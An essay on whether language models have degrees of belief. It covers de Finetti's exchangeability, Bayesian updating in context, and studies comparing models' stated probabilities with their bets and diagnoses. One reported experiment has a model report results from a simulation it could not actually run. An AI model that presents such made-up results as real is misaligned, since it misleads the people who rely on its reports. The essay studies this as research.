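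It is harder to say what a model has learned. Lewis's theorem assumes that the evidence is true, although *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization* (2022) extends it to evidence that may be false. When a user writes that inflation has fallen, the model receives only the user's statement. If users are sometimes wrong, a model that moves only part of the way to 0.9 may be conditionalising correctly on the fact that a user wrote the sentence. A tester must therefore specify whether the model should treat the evidence as true.

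### An unknown chance as a pattern of opinion

Suppose ten people with headaches take a new drug and seven recover within four hours. Someone who believes in objective chances will say that the drug has an unknown chance of working, and that the results are evidence about that chance. De Finetti needed another description because he thought objective chances did not exist.

He began with a judgement about order. A person regards the patients as exchangeable if, for them, the probability of a series of results depends only on how many successes and failures it contains. Seven recoveries followed by three failures are then exactly as probable as the same results in any other order. De Finetti's representation theorem states that if a person judges a series exchangeable however long it continues, their probability for any particular series of h successes and t failures has the form

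$$p = \int_0^1 \theta^{h}(1-\theta)^{t}\,\mu(d\theta)$$

where μ spreads a total weight of 1 over the numbers θ between 0 and 1. A believer in chances would write the same formula. For them θ is the drug's chance of working, the trials are independent given that chance, and μ is their opinion about what it is.

Schwarz (2025) sketches a proof in *De Finetti's Gambit*. The proof treats the ten patients as the start of a much longer series and first assumes you know how many patients in the whole series will recover. By exchangeability, every order of results is equally probable, so the first ten results are like ten balls drawn from an urn without replacement. When the urn is huge, removing ten balls hardly changes the proportions left, so the draws are practically independent. Averaging over your opinions about the proportion who will recover gives the formula.

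The series must be able to continue. If you shuffle one red card and one black card and turn over both, red-black and black-red are equally probable, so the draws are exchangeable. But you can't draw two reds or two blacks, and no mixture of independent draws with the same chance of red can rule out both outcomes.

The theorem lets de Finetti keep the mathematics of unknown chances while treating θ as part of a description of someone's opinions. On Schwarz's reading, to have an opinion about a chance is to have exchangeable opinions about outcomes. In the part of his 1974 preface that Bayesian Spectacles reprints, de Finetti calls the theorem a bridge between his approach and the older one. A language model could in principle learn from a series in this way without any notion of chance.

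### The prediction after seven successes in ten

Suppose that μ is uniform, so that no value of θ starts with more weight than another. The integral is then h! t!/(h + t + 1)!. Dividing the value for one more success by the present value gives the probability that the next patient recovers:

$$p(\text{success next}) = \frac{h+1}{h+t+2} = \frac{8}{12} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Now consider what this person expects to think after seeing the eleventh patient. If that patient recovers, the probability for the twelfth will be 9/13, and if not, 8/13. Weighting these by the probabilities of the two results gives

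$$\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{9}{13} + \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{8}{13} = \frac{26}{39} = \frac{2}{3}$$

so the prediction they expect to make next is the prediction they make now. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is a martingale, and statisticians call this the martingale property.

Coherence and exchangeability together imply that a person should not expect their probability for the next patient to rise or fall after one more result. Coherence requires the probability for the twelfth patient to equal the average of what it will be after each possible result for the eleventh. Exchangeability requires the eleventh and twelfth patients to have the same probability, because swapping them makes no difference. Someone who expected to be more optimistic after one more patient, whatever the result, would have no reason to wait for that result before becoming more optimistic.

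The personalist account does not require a uniform prior. A doctor who has seen many similar drugs might begin as if she had watched 50 successes and 50 failures. After 7 recoveries in 10 patients, she would put the probability of the next recovery at 57/110, or 0.52. Her opinions are also exchangeable, and she conditionalises just as correctly as someone with a uniform prior. After 700 recoveries in 1,000 patients, she would say 0.68 and the person with the uniform prior would say 0.70. Their opinions converge because both judge the recoveries exchangeable and neither began by ruling out values near 0.7.

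### Whether exchangeability assumes independence

Gillies follows de Finetti closely in most of *The subjective theory*, but he rejects the reduction of chances to exchangeability because, he argues, it brings back the objective facts it was meant to remove. We treat the patients' order as irrelevant because we think the trials really are independent, with no patient's recovery affecting another's. If the trials are dependent, a person who assumes exchangeability will go badly wrong, however coherent their beliefs are.

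Suppose a machine has alternated between success and failure for 100 trials, starting with a success. Anyone who noticed the pattern would expect a success next. The person with the uniform start has counted 50 of each and gives the next success a probability of 51/102, or one half. Exchangeable opinions ignore the order of outcomes by definition, so this person could never learn the pattern, however long it continued. For this kind of reason, Schwarz doubts that a rational person's opinions about all sequences should be exchangeable.

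The philosophers Brian Skyrms and Richard Jeffrey reply on the subjectivist's behalf that a person can use weaker symmetries than exchangeability. Under Markov exchangeability, for instance, the probability of a series depends only on its first result and how often each kind of result follows each kind. In the alternating series, a success has followed a failure 49 times out of 49. A uniform prior applied to those transitions gives the next success a probability of 50/51, or about 0.98. On this reply, a person who drops exchangeability on noticing the alternation had never fully held it, because they had always reserved some probability for patterned series. Holding exchangeability doesn't require a belief in objective independence, only the opinion that the order of the results would be uninformative.

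That seems enough to show that the subjectivist can describe the case without chances. But it does not explain why one symmetry suits the drug trial and another suits the machine. For that, de Finetti can appeal only to the person's careful judgement. Schwarz illustrates the problem with two scientists who see the same outcomes but start from different symmetries. One concludes that radium-227 has a half-life of 42 seconds, the other 42 years. Schwarz wants to call the second scientist mistaken, so he suggests that some starting opinions are objectively correct, which gives up much of de Finetti's subjectivism.

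Testers of language models face the same question, since they must decide which symmetry a model ought to respect.

### Testing models for the martingale property

Models can improve at a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. A popular explanation of this in-context learning is that the model is approximately applying Bayes' rule. The way models are pretrained gives good reason to expect this. Suppose the training text contained many series of results, each with its own success rate, and the rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1. After seven successes in ten trials, Bayes' rule would then give a probability of 2/3 that the next trial succeeds, and a model that gave the same answer would have the lowest pretraining loss.

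Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the explanation on now-old models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They imagined a drug company that has results for 50 of 100 patients and asks a model to fill in the rest. Since the order of the patients does not matter by design, the filled-in results should not, on average, shift the model's predictions. If they do, the model has in effect created evidence from its own predictions, which Falck and colleagues call an "introspective hallucination".

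In one experiment, Falck and colleagues gave the models a series of 50 zeros and ones to continue. Over 25 further digits, most models stayed within the range of a reference Bayesian calculation, though GPT-4 often did not. Over 100 further digits, more of them drifted out of that range. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property in the main test. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated it when the series described patients' symptoms and diagnoses in words. The researchers concluded that in-context learning in these models was not Bayesian.

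The result is narrower than it sounds, because a language model generates a series one item at a time. Its probability for the twelfth item is therefore the average of its predictions over its own possible eleventh items. The model can fail the test only by giving different positions different probabilities, which means it does not treat the series as exchangeable. A believer who suspected a trend would fail in the same way even while conditionalising perfectly. A model's token probabilities also conditionalise on the preceding text automatically, because together they define a probability for every possible text. This follows from how the model produces text and does not support the idea that the model has an opinion about the drug.

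*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) had models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with their earlier answers in view, and computed the exact probability of each option at every step. The probabilities also drifted over the early answers, which is harder to excuse because the models' own repeated answers gave them no new information about the question.

### Bayesian on average

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization*, trace the violations to the architecture. Models are given each token's position in the text, since without it "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would look alike. A model with this information can hardly ignore order completely. Chlon and colleagues argue that it should therefore be judged by its average performance over all orders of the same evidence. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that a model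 trained on coin tosses comes close to the best possible average, even though its prediction for any one order may be off.

They also measured how much the order of the digits affects a commercial model's probabilities. Shuffling 20 digits leaves the number of ones unchanged, but the model's probability for a one varied across shuffles with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. With 200 digits, the standard deviation was about 5 points. Averaging over several shuffles divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of shuffles, so 25 shuffles would reduce it from 10 points to 2.

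In another test they compared the log probability that the model gave to the last digit of a balanced series with and without the preceding digit included. The average difference fell from 0.74 for series of 10 digits to 0.26 for series of 50. For a person who started from a uniform μ, the differences would be about 0.11 and 0.02. An extra digit therefore changed the model's predictions less as evidence accumulated, but still many times more than it should have.

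Position information alone does not seem to explain effects of this size. When Chlon and colleagues trained small models from scratch on coin tosses, shuffling had practically no effect on a model without position information. In the models with position information, the standard deviation was no more than about 0.1 percentage points. The commercial model's much larger variation probably reflects its training on ordinary text, where order nearly always matters. If so, the model treats order as informative when the tester knows it isn't, which is roughly the reverse of the mistake Gillies warned about.

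If a model's answers follow Bayes' rule only on average, that is also a weak reason to attribute a belief to it. If half the people in a crowd overreact to each piece of news and the other half ignore it, their average opinion might move exactly as Bayes' rule requires even though no individual's opinion does. In any one conversation, the user presents the evidence in a single order, and the model's answer depends on that order.

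### Overreaction, and updates that contradict a model's own numbers

Some tests don't require exchangeability. A person who conditionalises can't predict which way their opinion about a fixed proposition will move, so their changes of mind should not depend systematically on where they started. Their total movement should also match the uncertainty they lose. If p is the probability now and p′ the probability after the evidence, then on average

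$$E\big[(p'-p)^2\big] = p(1-p) - E\big[p'(1-p')\big]$$

Someone who moves from 0.5 to either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal probability, satisfies this, because both sides equal 0.16. Someone who swings from 0.5 to 0.9 and back has moved a great deal but is no less uncertain. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied both checks to reasoning models choosing chemical experiments. The models overreacted, and new data overwrote most of their prior opinion at the first step. However, these checks use averages that the agent itself expects, so a model that conditionalises correctly could also fail them if its expectations about the data are mistaken.

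Other results are more favourable. Gupta, Corona and colleagues found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that models broadly followed Bayes' rule when predicting biased coins, and that most of their errors came from poor starting opinions, which de Finetti would not count as a failure to update. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* reports that among models that had only been pretrained, the larger and more capable ones updated their probabilities more consistently with the rule.

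In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) treated a model as an "information processing rule" that takes a prior and some evidence and returns a posterior. They measured how far that posterior was from the one Bayes' rule would give, using the model's own prior and likelihoods. Some ways of having a model take in evidence produced nearly Bayesian changes. With others, the model seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb, which often did better at the task than the exact Bayesian calculation.

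A model's direct answer can be accurate even when it conflicts with Bayes' rule applied to the model's other probabilities. In an invented example, a model gives a disease a prior of 0.5 and estimates that a symptom occurs in 90 per cent of people with the disease and 30 per cent of those without it. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior of 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 0.75. But when asked directly for the probability that a patient with the symptom has the disease, the model gives 0.6. If the prior is right and the true rates of the symptom are 60 and 40 per cent, 0.6 is correct, and 0.75 is wrong because it was calculated from the model's inaccurate rates.

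Chen and colleagues take their result as a sign that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong. On the personalist account, the result also leaves us unsure which numbers to count as beliefs. A good doctor sometimes reaches a sound diagnosis but gives poor reasons for it, and we would probably say that the doctor believes the diagnosis and misreports the rates. To say the same of the model, we would need evidence beyond the fact that 0.6 did better to show that 0.6 is an opinion and 90 per cent is a misreport.

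### Updating with and without reasoning

Filbry and colleagues used two games to find out when a model updates correctly. In Twenty Questions, the model asked yes-or-no questions to identify an animal and then judged how well each candidate fitted the answers. They calculated the correct posterior from the model's own estimates of how probable each answer was for each animal, so the game tested whether the model's judgements agreed with one another.

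The second game, ProteinWorld, used invented proteins so that the model could not rely on anything it had read. The prompt gave the prior and the distribution of each measurement for each protein, which determined the correct posterior. One example had four equally probable proteins and a single measurement of −1.47. For the protein "Xylocorein", measurements follow a bell curve with mean −0.78 and variance 0.43, so the density at −1.47 is 0.354. The density is 0.012 for "Nebulase" and practically zero for the other two. The posterior for Xylocorein is therefore 0.354/(0.354 + 0.012), or 0.967.

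The model Gemma 4 gave Xylocorein 0.643 and Nebulase 0.357 when it had to answer immediately. It picked the right protein and ruled out the two it should have, but left far too much probability on Nebulase. When it could reason at length first, it wrote out each density, applied Bayes' rule and gave Xylocorein exactly 0.967.

Across the study, none of the five models updated accurately without reasoning in either game. By the end, they assigned the true answer on average at least 30 percentage points less probability than a Bayesian program that chose its own questions or experiments. With reasoning, the newer models came very close to the correct posteriors in ProteinWorld, and their remaining errors came mostly from arithmetic mistakes or running out of room. In Twenty Questions, the largest Gemma 4 model stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

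Filbry and colleagues then made the proteins' properties depend on one another in ways that ruled out an exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation, which averages over many random samples. The results for one example, after two experiments, show what it did with and without the means to run one:

| Protein | Reference posterior | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and running code |
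|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 85% | 0% | 27% |
| Chronocortin | 36% | 10% | 55% | 37% |
| Luminase | 16% | 4% | 0% | 15% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 1% | 45% | 21% |

When the model could only reason, it described a simulation it could not run and reported results for it. When told not to simulate, it reasoned from the average properties of each protein and gave two of them a probability of zero. Updating by Bayes' rule can never correct that error, because the rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a prior of zero stays at zero. When the model could run code, it wrote a correct simulation and came within two percentage points of every reference figure.

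### Why training is not conditionalisation

In these experiments the evidence was in the context and the weights stayed fixed. Training also makes a model's probabilities respond to text, but it does so by gradient descent, not by conditionalising on everything the model reads. Gradient descent changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss on the latest batch of text.

A model with one weight w shows how a gradient step differs from conditionalising. Let its probability that the next word is "cut" be 1/(1 + e^(−w)), and start at w = 0, which gives 0.5. When the algorithm processes an article in which the next word is "cut", a gradient step increases w by the step size times (1 − the current probability). With a step size of 1, w becomes 0.5 and the probability 0.62. If the algorithm processes the same article again, the probability rises to 0.71. A person who conditionalises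 and knows that it is the same article keeps the same probability after the second reading. The model's new probability also depends on the step size, which the developers choose and which is not part of the evidence in the article.

If you took a false report as true and conditionalised on it, you would become certain of its content. Training a model on the report mainly makes its wording more probable in similar contexts, and the model may learn from the surrounding text that such reports tend to be false.

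Training can still shape how a model later responds to evidence. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes fine-tuning a model to revise its probabilities better as information arrives. The weight changes were not themselves belief revisions by Bayes' rule.

### Calculating a posterior and believing it

A statistician can work out what a client ought to believe, given the client's prior, without believing it herself. ProteinWorld sets a similar task. The prompt supplies the prior and the likelihoods, so a correct answer shows that the model can do the calculation, whether or not it believes the result. Twenty Questions is closer to a test of belief because the likelihoods are the model's own, but even the best model was not fully consistent on it.

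The same skill can also produce irrational updates. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) instructed models to follow various non-Bayesian rules, including one for motivated updating, and large models did so accurately. If a model will change its numbers by whichever rule it is given, its use of Bayes' rule on request reveals little about how its beliefs change, supposing it has any. But the study also found small departures from Bayesian updating that persisted when models were instructed to follow Bayes' rule. Because they persisted, these departures are a better candidate for the model's own way of responding to evidence, even though they are less rational.

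Explicit calculation does not rule out belief either. A doctor who works out on paper that a positive test leaves a 10 per cent probability of disease may have felt sure of the disease a minute earlier. If she accepts the result, the calculation has changed her belief. It counts as a change of belief because she stops expecting the symptoms of the disease and would now be surprised by a second positive test. A tester could check a model for the same effects. After the model has calculated 0.967 for Xylocorein, the tester could ask which value it expects from a different measurement, without mentioning the posterior, and see whether the answer reflects the new probability or the old one.

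There is some evidence that a model can update probabilities without writing out a calculation. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared the probabilities that models stated during games with estimates taken from their internal states. In the early rounds, the internal estimates followed Bayes' rule considerably more closely than the stated ones, but this agreement weakened as the games went on.

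## Whether the numbers guide what the system does

On Ramsey's account, a degree of belief disposes its holder to act. If a model updates a probability correctly but then makes decisions as if it hadn't, the new probability is not its degree of belief in Ramsey's sense.

A tester can check whether a model's decisions fit its stated probabilities by asking for a probability in one context and for a decision about the same case in another. The model then decides without seeing the number, so it can't choose an action merely to match it. If the two still fit, the fit must come from how the model handles the case in both contexts.

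### Bets against a market

A bet is the simplest decision to ask for. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (2025), Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the probabilities of events on the forecasting site Metaculus. In a separate prompt, they gave the models the market's probability and asked them to bet. A model that gives an event 60 per cent when the market gives it 70 should bet against the event.

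No model bet more than 79 per cent of the time on the side its own probability favoured, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, so they understood the task. When Pal and colleagues changed the goal from maximising money to maximising its logarithm, the models mostly bet in the same directions as before. Something steady other than the models' stated probabilities seems to have guided their bets.

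The betting prompt gave the models evidence that the first prompt lacked: the market's probability. A forecaster who starts at 60 per cent and learns that the market's probability is 70 might reasonably move to 67. She should still bet against the event, though less. If she moves all the way to 70, she has no reason to prefer either side, so we can learn little from which side she bets on. Some of the mismatches could therefore have arisen because the models deferred to the market rather than because they ignored their beliefs.

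Hofweber and colleagues suggest that a stronger belief is harder to give up, and a second experiment comes close to testing this. After a model answered a question, a simulated user told it that the answer was wrong, and Pal and colleagues recorded whether it changed its answer. They scored a model 1 if it always defended answers more often when it was more confident in them, and −1 if it always did the reverse. Over four sets of questions, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.44.

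The result for one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, depended heavily on the measure of confidence. On a set of factual questions, the model scored 0.64 when confidence was measured by counting repeated answers and −0.89 when it was measured by token probabilities. By the second measure, the model was almost always more likely to abandon an answer when its confidence was higher.

Models can also fail to act on a probability when the stakes are high. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, answering has a positive expected score only when confidence is above 90 per cent. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models often stated their uncertainty accurately but kept answering when mistakes were severely penalised, as if the penalty were close to zero.

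That could mean that the stated confidence was not a belief, or that it was a belief but the model did not value the points. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) narrows the possibilities by specifying the value of every outcome and using tasks with a known correct posterior, but a model may not decide according to the values it is given.

### A test that assumes no particular goal

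Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, leave the model's goal open. They ask whether any agent, whatever its preferences, could hold the stated probabilities as its real beliefs and still make the model's decisions. The agent need not always choose the best action. In a medical case, it sets the probability λ of taking each action a so as to maximise

$$\sum_a \lambda_a\big[b\,u(a,1)+(1-b)\,u(a,0)\big] - C(\lambda)$$

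where b is its degree of belief that the patient has the disease, and u gives the value of an action if the patient has it (1) or does not (0). Without the last term, the agent would always take the action with the highest expected value. C is a penalty that can, for example, make it costly to depart from a habit, so the agent sometimes takes a worse action.

The agent's preferences can depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. Otherwise, an observer could explain any set of diagnoses by assuming the model prefers to diagnose exactly those patients. Wilder makes the general point in *do llms have beliefs* that any behaviour can look rational to an observer who is free to attribute sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences.

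This model of choice has two consequences that a tester can check. The first is that once we know the agent's belief, we should learn nothing more from its decision about whether the patient is ill. Imagine 100 patients to whom an AI model gives a 30 per cent probability of heart disease. In separate contexts, it diagnoses the disease in 40 of them. If the 30 per cent reflects all the model's information about their hearts, the disease should be as common among those 40 as among the other 60. If instead 20 of the 40 have it and only 10 of the 60, the decisions must reflect information that the stated probability left out. Yamin and colleagues call this test conditional independence.

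The second consequence is that as the probability of disease rises, the agent should shift towards actions that are worth relatively more if the patient is ill. With only two actions, this means diagnosing the disease more often. If the model may also defer, meaning decline to diagnose, the rate of deferral can rise and then fall, because a sensible doctor defers most when the probability is in the middle of the range. Yamin and colleagues therefore score each action by how much more it is worth when the patient is ill than when the patient is well, and check whether the average score rises with the stated probability.

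For example, "no disease" might score 0, deferral 0.5 and "disease" 1. At a stated probability of 0.1, a model defers in 10 per cent of cases and otherwise answers "no disease", so its average score is 0.05. At 0.5, it defers in 60 per cent and splits the rest equally between the other two answers, for an average of 0.5. At 0.9, it defers in 10 per cent and otherwise answers "disease", for an average of 0.95. The average rises with the stated probability, so the model passes. Since nobody knows the right scores, a linear programme searches for the set most favourable to the model, and the model fails only if no set lets it pass.

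Neither test is enough alone. An agent that states random probabilities and takes random actions passes the first, because its actions carry no information about anyone's health. Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model passes both, its behaviour on the tested cases is indistinguishable from that of some agent who really holds the stated beliefs. They describe passing both as a failure to refute the reports, and a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

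### Four diagnosis tasks

Yamin and colleagues used records of heart disease and diabetes, and two sets of artificial cases from an expert's probabilistic models of fever and crying in children. They tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 at two settings, minimal and extensive reasoning.

All 16 pairings of model and task failed the test of conditional independence. Adjusting the stated probabilities for over- or underconfidence did not help. To find out how much information the probabilities left out, the researchers trained a program to predict whether each patient was ill, first from the stated probability alone and then from the probability together with the model's decision.

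| Model | Average reduction in prediction error from adding the decision | Tasks in which choices clearly rose with the stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, extensive reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

In half the pairings, the improvement was too small to distinguish from none. Some gaps were larger than the averages suggest. For example, DeepSeek's decisions about heart disease reduced the error by 22 per cent. Choices clearly rose with the stated probability in 9 of the 16 pairings, and clearly violated the rule only in Llama's decisions about fever. The results for the other six were compatible with choices that stayed level in places.

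A third test is whether a system's probabilities stay the same when its task changes, as they should if what an agent wants does not affect what it thinks is true. Yamin and colleagues asked for the same probabilities again, but announced that they would score the answers with de Finetti's quadratic penalty. GPT-5's and DeepSeek's probabilities changed about as much as when the original question was repeated. Llama's changed substantially more.

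The study also tested whether the models' probabilities were coherent. A patient's probability of disease before anyone learns their age should equal the average of the probabilities for each age group, weighted by how likely the patient is to belong to that group. The models typically violated this rule by much more than a statistical program trained on the true frequencies did. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

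So coherence and influence on decisions need separate tests. A doctor may put a patient's risk at 20 per cent, then say it is 30 per cent if the patient is over 60 and 25 per cent otherwise. Those numbers are incoherent, but she may still act on whichever one she has in mind. Conversely, a model could pass Andrews and Sarkar's test on every question and still make decisions that don't depend on its probabilities.

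A system can fail the first test even if a real belief guides its decisions. Suppose a model's degree of belief is 0.26 for some patients and 0.34 for others, but it reports both as 30 per cent. If it acts on the exact figures, its decisions will differ in ways that its reports can't explain. It will then fail the test because its reports are imprecise, not because it lacks a belief.

### One number behind sixteen answers

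Smolin and Wilder allow for imprecision by treating every answer, including the stated probability, as a noisy sign of an unobserved belief. They asked nine models 16 questions about each case, in separate contexts. For three questions, the models had to say how likely something was, as a percentage, a range or a verbal rating. For the other 13, they had to make decisions. The cases were patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments that might come out one way or the other.

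They assume that each case has a single degree of belief z, and that the probability of choosing the action in question j depends on it as follows:

$$\log\frac{\Pr(a_j=1)}{\Pr(a_j=0)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j>0$$

The two constants describe how the model responds to that question. If α is 4.16 and β is 3, for instance, the model recommends screening a patient 8 per cent of the time when z is 0.1, 50 per cent of the time when z is 0.2, and 83 per cent of the time when z is 0.3, so its threshold for screening is 0.2. The equation has to be this simple because one number with enough decimal places could encode all 16 answers without explaining them.

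Smolin and Wilder estimated the constants from one set of cases. For each new case, they inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases with different answers in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for less capable models. Replacing z with a pair of numbers did not detectably improve the predictions.

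For the best models, the stated percentage alone recovered over 90 per cent of this predictive power, measured as success above guessing. For example, if all the other answers predicted the order correctly 90 per cent of the time and the stated percentage did so 87 per cent of the time, the stated percentage would have recovered 37 of the 40 points above 50, or 92.5 per cent. By this test, asking a capable model for a number is a good way to learn what it will decide, at least in cases like these.

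Many of the decision questions were equivalent. A bet that gains 4 points if a patient is ill and loses 1 otherwise is worth accepting when the probability of illness exceeds 1/(4 + 1), or 20 per cent. The same threshold applies if missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one. A third version stated the 20 per cent threshold directly. Weaker models applied different thresholds to the three versions, and often needed a higher probability to accept the bet. The strongest model shown, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to the instructed thresholds and showed little of this effect of wording.

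A person who gives an event a 60 per cent chance but refuses a bet on it at two to one may be reluctant to gamble, or may use numbers loosely. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models can likewise have degrees of belief that they do not hold directly as probabilities. An observer could then predict a model's decisions from its stated numbers, but only after learning how each kind of question distorts those numbers.

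These results seem to conflict with the bets that Pal and colleagues recorded, but the models are newer and the questions differ. Smolin and Wilder offered no market price that might change the model's opinion between the two contexts. They also told the models to reason before answering, so a model could estimate a probability and then apply the stated rule. Making 12 of the 13 decisions is therefore somewhat close to giving the probability again. The remaining decision, whether to screen the patient when nobody has stated the costs, leaves more to the model.

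Alternatively, a model's probabilities might predict its decisions because both depend separately on the same symptoms. Two doctors who examine the same patients will agree about many of them, so an observer could predict one doctor's decisions from the other's probabilities, although the two share no state of mind. To measure this effect, a tester could predict one model's decisions from another model's probabilities. Only the improvement from using the first model's own probabilities would point to a belief of its own.

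### Four criteria for an internal belief

Ramsey's notion of belief is causal, and a correlation between answers cannot establish causation. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in a language model, so they recommend looking inside it. Researchers can read and alter every number in the model's layers, which nobody can do with a brain. They propose four criteria for calling an internal state a belief, each of which can be met to varying degrees.

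Accuracy requires the state to distinguish truths from falsehoods on matters where the model should know the answer, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain its success. This is compatible with the personalist view that a person's badly mistaken beliefs are still beliefs. The requirement serves the same purpose as charity in interpreting a foreign speaker, whom we first assume to be right about whether it is raining. The diagnosis and werewolf cases are poor tests of accuracy because even an ideal reasoner would often be uncertain about them.

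High accuracy is not enough, because other properties can coincide with truth in the test sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined probes that separated true sentences from false ones with over 80 per cent accuracy. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, so the probes had evidently detected something other than truth.

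Coherence requires the state to obey the rules of probability and to stay the same when someone rewords a sentence. The models violated this requirement in the diagnosis tasks, which counts against them. But coherence isn't enough either, because an internal record of what most Westerners believe might also be coherent.

Uniformity requires the same method of reading the state to work across subjects. Smolin and Wilder found a similar consistency in behaviour. When they estimated their equation from two of their three kinds of case, it accurately predicted the best models' decisions in the third. This suggests that those models turn likelihoods into decisions in much the same way across subjects, but it does not show that they store the likelihoods in the same form, which uniformity requires. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that the requirement is partly for the measurer's convenience.

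The last criterion, use, is closest to Ramsey's view because it requires the internal state to help determine what the model writes. Herrmann and Levinstein describe how to test this by intervention. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. A researcher alters the internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it registers as false. If the model then recommends a newspaper, the state was helping to produce the advice. Marks and Tegmark have edited states in this way to see whether a model's judgements of true and false change. Yamin and colleagues regard their tests as putting this criterion into practice, but those tests involve no interventions, so they can show only that the stated probabilities and the decisions are consistent with each other.

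Judging beliefs by whether they guide action also explains why a poor forecaster can still have them. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that a model's stated confidence is more closely tied to its behaviour than to the truth. This makes the stated confidence less useful to someone who wants to know when the model is right, but it mildly supports treating that confidence as belief, because a person's overconfidence also guides their actions.

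### Whether anything combines with the belief

On Ramsey's account, beliefs cause actions only in combination with desires. The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that nothing like this happens in a language model. Its token probabilities produce its output directly, without any desire, and the states that probes detect affect the output only by making some words more probable. In his view, neither the token probabilities nor these states play the role of belief.

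Goldstein adds that a probability could not serve as a value, because the two combine differently. Suppose two results cannot both happen. One has a probability of 0.3 and is worth 10 points, and the other has a probability of 0.2 and is worth nothing. The probability that one of them happens is the sum, 0.5. The expected value, given that one of them happens, is a weighted average, (0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 0)/0.5, or 6 points.

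A token probability is not an expected value, but it may depend on one. The formula that converts scores into token probabilities allows a score to reflect both a belief and a payoff. For example, a model might be offered a bet that gains 2 points if an event happens and loses 1 if it does not. If the model gives the event a probability of 0.5, its expected gain from accepting is 0.5 points. If it scored "accept" at its expected gain and "decline" at 0, then at a temperature of 1 it would accept 62 per cent of the time. With a belief of 0.2, the expected gain would be −0.4 points, and it would accept 40 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 0.1, it would accept 99 per cent of the time with a belief of 0.5 and 2 per cent with a belief of 0.2.

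The agent that Yamin and colleagues describe chooses in exactly this way if the penalty C is suitable. Goldstein mentions such agents in a footnote but does not pursue the idea. He concedes that the first part of his objection is "not definitive in principle", because a network could develop beliefs and desires in its deeper layers and use them to set the token probabilities.

The behaviour of the best models gives some support to that possibility. When Smolin and Wilder changed the payoffs, GPT-5.6 Terra changed its threshold roughly as an agent would if it weighed a belief against the stated values. Token sampling at the last step does not explain that change. But the experimenters supplied the values, so the model may have calculated with them without having any desires. The diagnosis tasks come closer to testing for the model's own preferences, because the prompts did not include payoffs.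 Choices there usually moved in the right direction, although the linear programme could use whichever preferences fitted best. The models that kept answering under severe penalties fit Goldstein's picture better.

The second part of Goldstein's objection is that even a model with suitable internal states would produce outputs too incoherent to count as rational action. The strength of this objection depends on how often such incoherence occurs, which he leaves partly open. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) repeatedly asked models the same questions, chosen so that neither ambiguity nor indifference could excuse a change of answer. Leading models rarely contradicted themselves, though models fine-tuned on narrow tasks often did. This result, together with the success of Smolin and Wilder's predictions, makes widespread incoherence a weaker reason to deny that the best models have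 beliefs. It does not rule out the occasional failures that Goldstein expects because of how models generate text.

Altering a model's internal state could test more directly whether it combines its beliefs with its values. Suppose a probe reads the model's probability for some event as 0.2, and the model refuses two bets on the event, one that gains 2 points or loses 1 and one that gains or loses 1 point. A researcher could alter the internal state until the probe reads 0.4. The first bet is worth accepting if the probability is above 1/3, and the second if it is above 1/2, so a model that weighs its belief against the payoffs should now accept the first and still refuse the second. If it accepted both, the change might only have made it more likely to say "accept".

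## Whose belief the number would be

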